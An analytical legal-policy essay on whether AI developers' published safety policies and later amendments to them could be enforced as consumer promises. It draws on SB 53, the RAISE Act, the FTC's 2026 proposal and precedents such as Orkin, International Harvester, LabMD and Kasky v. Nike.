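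Anthropic has written some promises to end under stated conditions. In an appendix to version 3.4 of its safety policy, it commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic could therefore resume development without amending the policy once it believed it no longer had a significant lead. But an outsider would struggle to verify what Anthropic believes.

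Anthropic also labels some of its plans as provisional, describing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion to the policy, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to find weaknesses in its own weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and recorded in October 2026 that it had finished early. No reader of that entry could reasonably have taken the goal for a guarantee.

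Other promises are much firmer. Anthropic writes that "Specifics may change" in its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but that the measures will stay at least as robust. This amendment clause is narrow because it lets Anthropic replace a filter, but not with a weaker one. If Anthropic weakened these protections on a model already in use, citing the words "living document" in the introduction would be a poor answer to a customer who had relied on the specific promise.

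Google DeepMind's policy contains a similar tension. The company says in the section on updates that it may revise its testing and safeguards "where needed to ensure risk remains adequately assessed and addressed". Under that wording, removing a safeguard purely to save money would be hard to justify. The general sentence in the overview is broader, although it too refers to changes made as the company gains experience. A developer would keep the widest freedom to amend by not stating a purpose for its amendments, but customers would then have more reason to doubt the whole policy.

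Clear conditions have a commercial cost, because customers find a safeguard that may disappear next year less attractive than one that seems permanent. It is reasonable for the developer to bear that cost when it makes the promise, since otherwise customers lose out when the promise changes. GovAI took a similar view of Anthropic's 2026 revision, preferring that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it will not keep. But it also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A rule that rewarded clear conditions would probably make policies more honest and some of them less ambitious.

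### Who would have to consent

A person can consent to a new use of their own data, but a customer cannot accept a weaker safeguard on behalf of the other people the safeguard protects. This is true even of the people the customer serves. If a hospital built a patient service on a developer's model and the developer asked for consent to remove a safeguard, the hospital's purchasing department would answer, and the patients would probably never learn of the request.

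One solution would be to ask for consent from a body that represents wider interests. Anthropic has to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it changes the policy, but only the board has to approve the change. OpenAI presents material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to the safety committee of its foundation's board "for oversight", but does not say that the committee can block them. Giving the trust or the committee a veto would bring either arrangement closer to consent. But that body would still be inside the company's own structure, and the people at risk would have had no part in choosing it.

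A government agency would have a better claim to speak for the public. But a developer that needed an agency's permission to amend its policy would effectively be under a licensing system, which goes far beyond anything the FTC imposed in the privacy cases.

### Four ways to handle a change

If consent is a poor fit, a regulator or court could still ask for something less. The four main options differ most in whom they help.

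| Remedy | What existing customers get | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | A say over changes to their own service | Nothing, if the customers agree |
| Old terms for existing customers | The safeguard they bought, until their contract ends | Very little |
| Advance notice and a right to leave | Time to move, ideally with a refund | Time to object before the change |
| Publication with reasons | An explanation | The same explanation |

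Opt-in consent, the remedy in all three privacy orders, could work for changes to a filter but not for changes to a safeguard that all customers share, because one customer's refusal would block the change for everyone.

A company that keeps the old terms for existing customers does not need to ask for their consent. Anthropic used a version of this remedy in August 2025, when it changed its consumer terms so that it could train its models on people's chats, which it had not previously done by default. Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train only on new or resumed chats, and only if the user allowed it.

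Existing users had until 28 September to choose, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could refuse training and keep their accounts. Anthropic would keep users' chats for up to five years if they agreed, compared with 30 days if they refused. The change did not cover business customers, who had separate terms.

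This follows the Gateway order fairly closely, because Anthropic separated old data from new and asked for permission. But it had two weak points. If a user who had agreed reopened a chat from the previous spring, the new terms appear to have covered its existing messages. TechCrunch also reported that the pop-up for existing users had a prominent "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch that was already on. A user who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch had acted deliberately but had not necessarily decided to allow training, so the FTC could reasonably question whether that was opt-in consent.

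The arrangement was possible because every chat has a date and an owner. A developer could do the same with a filter by keeping it on for customers who signed up before the change. This would best preserve what those customers paid for, but it would make the public little safer than dropping the filter for everyone. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could open a new account, where the filter would be off.

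Advance notice with a right to leave is more promising for safety policies than it was for privacy. In the Facebook case, the FTC did not think notice alone was enough, and users who left Facebook could not take back information the company's partners had already seen. A business that leaves an AI developer after several months' warning and gets a refund recovers most of what it gave up. It still has to pay to rebuild its product, so the notice period would need to reflect how long rebuilding takes.

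Advance notice also helps people who are not customers. Researchers, journalists and regulators could examine the change and object while the old safeguard was still running. Under the clauses now in force, the public may learn of a change on the day it happens or up to a month later. Emergencies would have to be an exception, because a long notice period could be dangerous if, for example, a safeguard turned out to be causing harm.

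**Publication with reasons** is the least burdensome of the four, and its value depends heavily on the reasons given. Anthropic has explained some changes better than others. In version 3.4, it explained in some detail why it no longer shares complete Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. The company was growing, and some of the information was sensitive enough to restrict internally. In version 3.3, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but wrote in the changelog only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

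Advance notice and published reasons would suit most changes to a safety policy, along with refunds for customers who paid for a safeguard they are about to lose. Opt-in consent makes sense only when a safeguard mainly protects the customer who would give it.

### What California and New York require

Laws in California and New York require developers to publish changes to their safety policies and give reasons for them. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and its duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

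The two laws treat changes to a safety policy almost identically. The relevant provisions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both apply mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Such a company must:

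- publish a safety policy, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it
- describe in it how the company will revisit and update the policy, including any criteria that trigger an update
- review the policy at least once a year
- publish any materially modified version within 30 days, with a justification for the modification.

Neither law requires the company to ask its customers, warn them in advance or let them leave. Neither limits how far it can weaken its policy or defines a "material" modification. A company could adopt a weaker policy on 1 March, begin following it the same day, and explain the change on 30 March.

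During that four-week gap, the company's website could still display the old policy. Customers who signed up then would be relying on a promise the company had already abandoned, which is close to ordinary deception under Section 5. A careful company would do what Anthropic promises and publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

Both laws also ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk here is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban covers smaller developers of such models too. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own policies.

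These bans strengthen the duty to explain. A developer could break the law by saying it removed a filter because the filter did not work, if its tests showed that the filter worked well and the real reason was cost. But both laws excuse a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The FTC's deception test has no such exception.

It is not always clear which document the duty to explain covers. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its policy under SB 53, and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Either company could therefore argue that the statute does not require it to publish a justification for changing its better-known policy. California could answer that the law defines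 a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is easier to apply because it is not limited to one document.

These laws help a developer relying on its right to amend because they require large developers to review their policies every year and to describe how they will update them, so customers can hardly be surprised that a policy changes at all. But both laws also state that their duties add to those under other laws. Even if a developer complied with SB 53 by publishing a thorough justification on time, the FTC could still argue that applying the change to existing customers was unfair.

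New York may eventually require more. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and it may consider requiring developers to send it their safety policies. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it after any "material change". The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) shows that this statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not changes in its safety policy. The office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to require developers to publish amendments earlier. But that power covers reporting and publication, so it would be much harder to interpret it as allowing the office to require customers' consent.

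## Whether consumers rely on safety policies

California and New York can require developers to explain amendments to their safety policies even if no customer ever reads the policies. The FTC has to consider customers, although it need not show that a claim deceived any particular one, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in comments to the agency. Evidence that people rely on safety policies would help the FTC show that the promises in them are material, but there is little such evidence.

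### Technical documents as claims to consumers

A safety policy is long and technical, and ordinary customers are not its main readers. But a developer that publishes one on its website is addressing anyone who visits. Even the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes much of the FTC's recent thinking on AI, accepts that Section 5 could apply. It wrote that published AI policies "could, in principle, mislead reasonable consumers", and that express claims about a product's policies could count as representations, particularly in consumer advertising.

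The FTC would therefore do better to start with a launch announcement than with the policy. If a developer announces that a new model runs under its strictest safeguards, buyers see that claim without reading the policy that defines them. Likewise, 1Health's customers could see the padlocks on its web pages without reading its privacy policy.

The subject of the promise also matters. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups, list the FTC's recent AI cases, all of which involved claims to customers about what a product could do for them. The claims concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text, a chatbot sold as a substitute for a lawyer, facial recognition, weapons screening, and the money customers could earn with a conversational AI product. A promise to keep a weapons filter running fits this pattern, but a promise to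 pause training at some future threshold does not, since a subscriber gets the same model today whether or not the developer would pause. To act on a promise to pause, the FTC would have to show that buyers care how a developer behaves as well as what its product does.

### Sincere promises that a developer later withdraws

In an ordinary fraud suit, breaking a promise is fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it, but the FTC does not have to prove bad intent. Its 1983 policy statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices it has found misleading. In the Gateway case, the FTC did not allege that the company was already planning to rent out customers' details when it promised not to in 2001.

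Sincerity is therefore no defence for a developer that breaks a promise still in force. If the developer withdraws the promise first, the answer depends on how long customers could reasonably have expected it to last. The developer with 40,000 business customers might have described its biological weapons filter in any of these ways:

- **"We run this filter."** This describes the present. Dropping the filter next year would not make the statement false, although a customer might still have assumed that the filter would stay.
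- **"We will run this filter for as long as we sell this model."** The promise includes its own duration. If the developer switches the filter off in September and goes on selling the model, what it told the May customers was untrue, however openly it announces the change. The FTC could allege deception as well as unfairness.
- **"We will run this filter."** This is the hard case, and many real commitments resemble it. A customer could reasonably expect the filter to last at least as long as a twelve-month contract, and the developer would reply that its policy warned of changes.

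Sincerity can still matter to the timing, because a developer may stop meaning a promise some time before deleting it. Anyone who buys in between relies on a commitment the developer has already given up. Only internal records would show when the developer gave it up. An investigator examining Anthropic's 2026 revision, for example, might ask when the company's leaders concluded that they could not protect future models against state-backed hackers in time, and what the company was telling customers then.

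But a company may doubt that it can keep a difficult commitment and still leave it on its website because it is trying to meet it. Nothing Karnofsky has published shows that Anthropic had secretly given up trying. If the FTC treated every private doubt as deception, companies would have good reason to stop publishing plans.

### Whether a safety policy affects what people buy

No published survey or procurement study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a developer's safety policy affects which AI product people choose. The indirect evidence is mixed.

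Developers advertise safety. In its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC quoted marketing that included Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The FTC could treat such advertising as evidence that customers care about safety, as it did with 1Health's promises about privacy. But the description lists safety alongside two other qualities, so it is weak evidence of which one attracts customers.

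Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation go further, writing that developers compete on the different commitments they advertise and that consumers "select among them accordingly". This claim would help the FTC prove materiality, but the groups offer no survey to support it. They do cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The study shows that people want to know how a company directs its model, but not that they would pay more or change supplier to find out.

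State lawsuits also treat safety claims as important to consumers. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction among the alleged dangers. In her article on the FTC's demands, Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general brought another consumer protection suit on 14 October over what OpenAI had told users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

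These are allegations, and the dangers they describe are largely to users and their children. A parent cares whether a chatbot might encourage a teenager to self-harm. It is much less clear that the same parent chose the chatbot because its developer guards its model weights from foreign spies.

There is some evidence against reliance. Karnofsky mentions customers who ask Anthropic for exemptions from its weapons filters, and they regard the safeguard as a drawback. A developer accused of deception would probably call a few of them as witnesses. ICLE also warns that although the FTC often presumes that express claims are material, a court may not extend this presumption to a general slogan. By that standard, the word "safe" alone would probably not be presumed material, but a promise to block help with biological weapons would have a better chance.

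Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A researcher could show two groups of business buyers the same model at the same price, tell only one group about the safety promise, and compare how many in each would buy it. A tender that awards points for a supplier's safety policy would be even more convincing, because the buyer wrote it before any lawsuit. The FTC may also find useful evidence in the marketing materials it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a sales team told hospitals that the safety policy set its model apart, the company would struggle to argue that customers did not care about the policy.

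ICLE separately argues that competition already protects consumers, who can compare products, test them and switch. This is plausible for accuracy, since a user can ask two chatbots the same question and check the answers. But customers cannot test whether a developer would withhold a dangerous model, or how well it guards its weights. They have to take these promises on trust, so a false one could go unnoticed for years.

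### Other audiences for a safety policy

The best evidence of reliance comes from people who are not buying anything, and other bodies of law protect most of them.

| Audience | Evidence that it relies on safety policies | Main legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Developers advertise safety, but no survey links a policy to purchases | Section 5 and state consumer protection laws |
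| Business customers | No procurement study; some ask for exemptions from safeguards | Contract law, and Section 5 in some cases |
| Investors | No direct evidence | Securities fraud law |
| Employees | Teams at Anthropic changed their work to meet its policy | Contract and employment law |
| Governments | California and New York built laws around existing policies | Their own statutes and purchasing contracts |
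| General public | Little sign that people change their behaviour because of a policy | Disclosure laws, and injury suits after harm occurs |

A business customer's contract often states that it contains the whole agreement between the two companies, which would make it hard to enforce a promise that appears only on the developer's website. A large customer that cared about a safeguard could have asked for it in writing, and a court might wonder why it did not. A ten-person company that signs up online has no chance to ask for such a term, so it has a better claim to the FTC's protection.

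Investors have to prove more than the FTC does. A shareholder who sues for securities fraud must generally show that the company made a material false statement knowingly or recklessly, so a company that sincerely believed its statement has a defence. Courts are also wary of treating a code of conduct as a guarantee. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders whose chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. Developers would like to describe their safety policies as aspirational too, which would be fair for a phrase such as "further review" but much less so for a promise not to release a model.

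For employees, the closest precedent may be *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2000. Pacific Bell had told its managers they would have job security unless a change materially affected its business plan, and it later ended the policy without showing that such a change had occurred. The court allowed this because the policy had been in force for a reasonable time, the company had given reasonable notice, and it had not taken away benefits employees had already earned.

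This resembles the privacy rule, but the managers had a personal stake in the promise. An engineer who joins a developer because of its safety policy has usually earned only her salary under it, and she keeps that if the policy changes.

Governments probably rely on safety policies more than anyone else, but they have the least need for consumer law because they can change the law themselves. A legislature that modelled a statute on developers' policies can amend it if the developers weaken those policies. Members of the public have the most to lose, but many have never dealt with the developer, so they have the weakest claim as consumers.

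### Kasky v. Nike

A company may address the public and its customers in the same statement. The California Supreme Court considered such statements in *Kasky v. Nike* in 2002. In the 1990s, journalists and labour groups accused Nike's Asian suppliers of underpaying and mistreating the workers who made its shoes. Nike responded with press releases and with letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It wrote that its suppliers followed local wage laws and that the workers were protected from physical and sexual abuse.

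Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's laws against unfair competition and false advertising, alleging that Nike's statements were false. He did not claim to have bought shoes because of them. At the time, California let people bring such suits on behalf of the public.

The dispute turned on whether Nike's statements were commercial speech, meaning roughly speech that promotes a sale. The First Amendment gives the government far more room to punish falsehoods in advertising than in public debate. By four votes to three, the court held that Nike's statements were commercial, after looking at three things:

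1. The speaker was in business, selling shoes and clothing.
2. The intended audience included buyers and people likely to influence them. Universities, for example, buy a great deal of sports equipment.
3. The content included factual claims about Nike's own operations, which the company made to promote sales.

The court distinguished these claims from Nike's fully protected opinions on public questions, such as whether globalisation is good for poor countries or how responsible a company should be for its suppliers' factories.

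A safety policy contains both commercial and noncommercial speech, and Anthropic's current policy separates the two. Its recommendations to the whole industry contribute to public debate. Its statement that it runs certain filters on its own models is a factual claim about its business, much like Nike's claims about wages. A developer could not avoid having such a claim treated as commercial speech by arguing that mainly journalists and officials read the policy, because the court in Nike's case counted people who influence buyers as part of a commercial audience.

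Safety policies are less like Nike's statements in other respects. Nike described conditions that it said already existed, while many commitments in a safety policy concern future models. Kasky also alleged that Nike wanted to protect its sales, whereas Karnofsky describes a policy meant to prepare Anthropic's staff and influence future regulation. A court following *Kasky* would probably treat a launch announcement as commercial speech, but it could rule either way on a commitment to pause.

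The decision is also limited as a precedent. The court ruled before any trial, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factory conditions. Federal courts do not have to follow a state court's reading of the First Amendment. California voters changed the law in 2004, so a private plaintiff like Kasky would now have to show that he lost money or property.

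*Kasky* is still helpful on materiality because Nike thought the accusations about its workers' pay worth answering, even though pay doesn't change the shoe. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the same court let people sue over locks falsely labelled as made in the United States, even if the locks worked perfectly. It reasoned that some buyers care where a product comes from or how a company made it, and gave conflict-free diamonds as an example. Some buyers may similarly prefer a developer that takes care not to endanger strangers, but someone would have to produce evidence of this.

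### The FTC's July 2026 proposal

The FTC has recently taken a broad view of what AI companies promise. On 1 July 2026, it released a proposed policy statement about developers that secretly steer their models' answers. President Trump had ordered the agency the previous December to issue such a statement, and the commissioners voted 2–0 to request comments, according to the FTC.

According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), the agency argued that AI companies have explicitly and implicitly promised consumers that their systems will try to give the best and most accurate answer they can within the limits of their technology and resources. The explicit promises come from marketing. The implicit one comes partly from the nature of the product, because companies sell AI as a tool for solving the user's problems, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

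A company that trains its model to pursue a goal users don't expect, without telling them, may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that alters factual answers to correct what it considers "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception. A company could avoid liability by disclosing such goals prominently, but the disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the goals departed from what users expect.

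The FTC's evidence on reliance is thin. Its main figure is that people accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. PPC Land traced the figure to a Forbes column citing research by Anthropic, but described it as the share of users who do not check. These measures differ because one person might check some answers and not others. The FTC also cited Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for personal guidance, including on relationships and spirituality.

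Both findings suggest that people trust the answers they get, but neither shows why they chose the product. People who never check an answer may also never have seen the marketing. The figures also have little bearing on safety policies, because someone can trust a chatbot's medical advice without knowing that its developer has a policy on biological weapons.

The proposal would still matter to developers if the FTC adopted it. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) argues that a company can currently say that consumers expect nothing in particular about its system's internal objectives. Under the proposal, the FTC would start by assuming that consumers expect accuracy, and the company would have to overcome that assumption through disclosure. The article goes too far in concluding that principles from internal policies and voluntary commitments would become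 enforceable obligations, because a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law. The law firm BCLP (2026) says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

But if general marketing can imply a promise to aim for accuracy, describing a model as "safe" might imply a promise to maintain reasonable safeguards. The FTC has not made this argument. To do so, it would need to explain what "safe" means to an ordinary buyer, who may be thinking of scams or offensive answers instead of catastrophes.

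The proposal could also raise legal questions about the safeguards themselves. A weapons filter, for example, deliberately stops a model from doing what a user asks. PPC Land notes that the FTC did not define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins. An open refusal does not deceive users, but a company might need to disclose that its model quietly gives vaguer answers to dangerous questions. A published safety policy could help provide that disclosure, although the FTC would not accept a warning that users were unlikely to see.

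The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. A record from the end of August still listed it as proposed, and the agency does not appear to have finalised it by early December 2026. The statement covers only deception. ICLE notes that the FTC took no position on whether the same conduct might be unfair. In all three privacy cases, the FTC challenged retroactive changes as unfair.

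### Free-speech objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that developers make editorial judgments when they decide what a model learns from and how it should behave. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court recognised similar choices by social media companies as protected speech. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers either to change how they report or to carry a permanent disclaimer. They also object that the FTC's examples, such as "equity", single out one side of a political argument.

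The groups point out that the FTC cited no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data to show what people expect from AI. They add that the FTC's own quotations undermine the idea that AI companies all make the same promise, because xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking" while Anthropic also emphasises safety and security.

ICLE reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that a chatbot's answers are expression, and that the First Amendment generally protects even false statements outside commerce. It would limit the FTC to policing concrete, material misrepresentations in advertising and marketing. It regards xAI's slogan as puffery, and notes that the major companies warn users about errors. OpenAI, for instance, states that "Accuracy will never reach 100%."

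The best reply to these objections is that a safety policy case would not require the FTC to judge any model's answers, only to compare what a developer said about its own conduct with what it did. Neither set of critics rules this out. The three groups accept that the FTC has authority over marketing and security claims, and ICLE says the agency may investigate whether companies honour their concrete representations. The disclaimers ICLE collected are also irrelevant, because a customer who is warned that a chatbot makes mistakes has not been told that its developer may remove a safeguard.

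The complaint about missing surveys is harder to answer. It is weaker when the company made a written commitment, because the FTC can often presume that an express claim is material. If the agency wanted to infer a safety promise from a general slogan, it should first find out how consumers understand the slogan.

The remedy is a harder problem. According to the three groups, the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. A developer that deletes its promise has already done that. If the FTC instead ordered the developer to keep a filter running for existing customers, the developer could argue that the government was dictating what its model may output.

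The Supreme Court's decision in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) offers a way around this First Amendment objection. Two Minnesota newspapers published a source's name after promising to keep it secret, and he lost his job. The newspapers argued that the First Amendment protected their decision to print true information. The court disagreed, because the law required everyone to honour such promises and the newspapers had chosen to make this one. An order to maintain a filter would similarly hold a developer to a restriction it had chosen.

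In *Cohen*, reporters made a promise to one man, who gave them documents in return. The business that signed a twelve-month contract while the developer was advertising its filter is in a fairly similar position. Someone who only read the policy gave the developer nothing in return, so the case would help them much less.

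## Whether weakening a safety policy causes an injury the FTC can act on

Even a customer who chose a developer for its safety policy may suffer no legally recognised injury when the developer weakens that policy. The FTC charged the retroactive changes in all three privacy cases as unfair, so it had to meet the three-part unfairness test, which first requires a substantial injury. The companies settled, and no judge tested the injuries the FTC alleged. The FTC and the courts have examined injury much more closely in cases about termites, tractors and a medical laboratory.

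### Orkin's broken price promise

Between 1966 and 1975, the pest-control company Orkin sold termite treatment with a "lifetime" guarantee. Customers kept the guarantee by paying an annual renewal fee, and each contract stated the amount, such as $18 or $37. Orkin could adjust the fee only if the owner altered the building's structure.

In August 1980, Orkin began telling these customers that their fees would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. It sent notices to about 207,000 people, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (11th Cir. 1988). By August 1984, Orkin had raised fees for 142,902 customers, and it estimated that the increase had brought in $7,515,674 through 1984, or about $53 per customer over roughly four years.

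The FTC charged Orkin only with unfairness. Orkin replied that breaking a contract is not an unfair practice unless the company also deceives someone. The court disagreed and upheld the FTC's finding on each part of the test:

1. **Injury.** Customers paid more for a service they had already bargained for, and lost the certainty of a fixed price. Each customer lost little, but a small harm to many people can be substantial.
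2. **Benefits.** Customers got no better service in return for the higher fee. Orkin did not contest this point on appeal.
3. **Avoidance.** Nothing in the contracts warned customers that the fee might rise, and they had no good way to escape the increase once it came.

The court also held that Orkin's intentions were irrelevant. Orkin had acted on legal advice that it could end the fixed fee after a reasonable time, but the unfairness test depends on the effect on consumers. Good faith would therefore not be a defense for a developer that weakened its safety policy, although its reasons for the change might count as benefits.

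The FTC's *In the Matter of Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc* (1986) required the company to restore the old fees and notify every affected customer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1989.

Orkin is the closest litigated parallel to a weakened safety policy, because the company openly changed the terms of a continuing service that people had already bought. A court upheld a finding of unfairness without deception, so the case supports the idea behind the privacy cases better than the privacy settlements do.

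But Orkin made its promise in a signed contract, while a developer usually makes its safety promises on its website. The FTC reasoned that whether Orkin had been unfair depended largely on what customers could properly have expected under their contracts. It also noted that the contracts Orkin used before 1966 and after 1975 expressly allowed fee increases, which suggested that the ones in between did not. A developer that reserves the right to amend its policy is more like Orkin in the years when its contracts allowed increases. On this point, the Orkin decision, which a court reviewed, helps developers more than 1Health does.

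### What a customer would lose

Orkin's customers could see their loss on their bills. The developer with 40,000 business customers charges them the same price after it switches off its biological weapons filter, and its model then refuses fewer requests. The FTC would have to show that the filter was worth something to those customers, for instance because they had paid more for this model than for a similar one without a filter.

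Some businesses could show a direct cost. A company that sells laboratory software might have told its clients that the model blocks dangerous requests, and would now have to buy a separate filter or switch to another model. If each of the 40,000 businesses had to spend $200 on a replacement, the total would be $8 million, slightly more than Orkin collected. But a business that never cared whether the model blocked those requests would not buy a replacement and might lose nothing.

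The FTC could add that customers had lost the assurance they were promised, much as Orkin's customers lost the certainty of a fixed fee. That argument would be weak on its own, because Orkin's customers had also lost money. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that emotional and other subjective harms will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a customer who only feels less comfortable with a developer would probably not meet the requirement of substantial injury.

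The customer's loss is even harder to identify when the developer drops a promise to pause training at some future threshold. A current subscriber might benefit by getting a better model sooner.

### Unlikely but grave harm

A biological weapons filter is mainly meant to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said it is not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but that an injury can be substantial if there is "a significant risk of concrete harm". Whether the FTC could treat weakening the filter as an injury depends largely on how unlikely a harm can be before it counts as speculative.

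The best-known example is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). The company had made about 1.3 million petrol-powered tractors since 1939. If someone loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, petrol could spurt out and catch fire. In the twelve injury accidents the FTC knew of, one person died and eleven suffered burns, some of them disfiguring. The accident rate was less than 0.001% over more than 40 years.

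The FTC found International Harvester's failure to give an adequate warning unfair. It did not consider the company's silence deceptive, because a tractor with such a small risk was still fit for normal use. The company's eventual warning campaign, which included letters to 630,000 tractor operators, cost about $2.8 million, and the FTC had "no doubt" that the injuries justified the expense. It issued no order because the company had already given the warning and stopped making petrol tractors.

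The FTC relied on this decision decades later in its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. A music-sharing program that LabMD's billing manager used at work had exposed a file with personal information about roughly 9,300 patients. A data security company downloaded the file and tried to sell its services to LabMD. There was no evidence that any other outsider had taken the file from the network, or that any patient had suffered identity theft.

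An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD because the agency had not proved that the company's poor security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The full Commission reversed that ruling in July 2016. It interpreted "likely to cause" to mean a "significant risk" of injury rather than a probability of it, so a low chance could be enough if the injury would be serious. WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision, Articulates Standard for Substantial Injury* notes that the Commission called International Harvester "the quintessential unfairness case".

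In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order while LabMD appealed. The judges did not think that "likely" could "include something that has a low likelihood", and they doubted that a purely intangible harm was enough. In this preliminary ruling, the court decided only that LabMD had raised a serious legal question.

The final decision, the Eleventh Circuit's *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), did not answer that question. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair. They cancelled the order because it required a "reasonably designed" security programme without naming any specific conduct LabMD had to stop. An order requiring a developer to maintain "adequate safeguards" could fail for the same reason, but an order to keep a particular filter running would be much more definite.

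A simple calculation shows how much depends on the meaning of "likely". The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that switching off a filter raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 in 100,000, and that the attack would kill 100,000 people:

0.00001 × 100,000 deaths = 1 expected death per year

An expected death is an average, and in almost every year nobody would die. The tractors caused one known death in more than 40 years, so switching off the filter would be at least 40 times as deadly on average. This risk could easily be a substantial injury under the Commission's interpretation in LabMD, but probably not under the appeals court's, because the change has a 0.001% chance of causing an attack in a given year.

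The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the increase were 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths would fall to one per century, fewer than the tractors caused. In International Harvester, the FTC said it would use the best indirect evidence when it had no experience of a danger. For an AI model, that would include the developer's own safety tests, but those may be inconclusive, as Anthropic has found.

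International Harvester is also weaker support for acting on rare disasters than its low accident rate suggests. The risk from any one tractor was tiny, but with 1.3 million tractors in use for decades, some injuries were almost certain. By the time the FTC ruled, twelve people had been hurt. The FTC wrote in the same decision that unfairness cases usually involve harm that has already happened. Removing a filter might never hurt anyone, so the FTC would have to rely on LabMD's broader reading of "likely".

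That reading would now be harder to defend. The appeals court was sceptical of it in 2016, when courts still had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024.

In its 2018 LabMD decision, the court wrote that an unfair practice must also violate a well-established public policy, found in a statute, court decisions or the Constitution. This would have been a serious obstacle for the FTC, since there is no long-standing legal duty to keep a voluntary AI safety promise. But in January 2026, the same court called that passage "incorrect" and unnecessary to the 2018 decision, according to the FTC's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

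### Whether customers could avoid the injury

A customer who dislikes a weaker safety policy can look for another developer, but the FTC did not accept a similar argument from Orkin. Some of Orkin's competitors testified that they would take over the old contracts at the same fees. However, their sample contracts allowed later increases, for instance after the fifth year, so a customer who switched would still have lost the fixed price. Customers would also have had to spend time finding a reliable company.

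AI customers would face much the same problem, because the leading developers all reserve the right to amend their policies. A business that switched developers would pay to rebuild its product and still rely on a policy that the new developer could change.

Whether customers can avoid the injury depends heavily on how long they are committed. A subscriber who pays monthly can leave within weeks with little loss, so the FTC would struggle to show that the injury was unavoidable. It would have a much stronger case for a business with eight months left on its contract, unless the developer offers a refund and enough time to switch to another provider.

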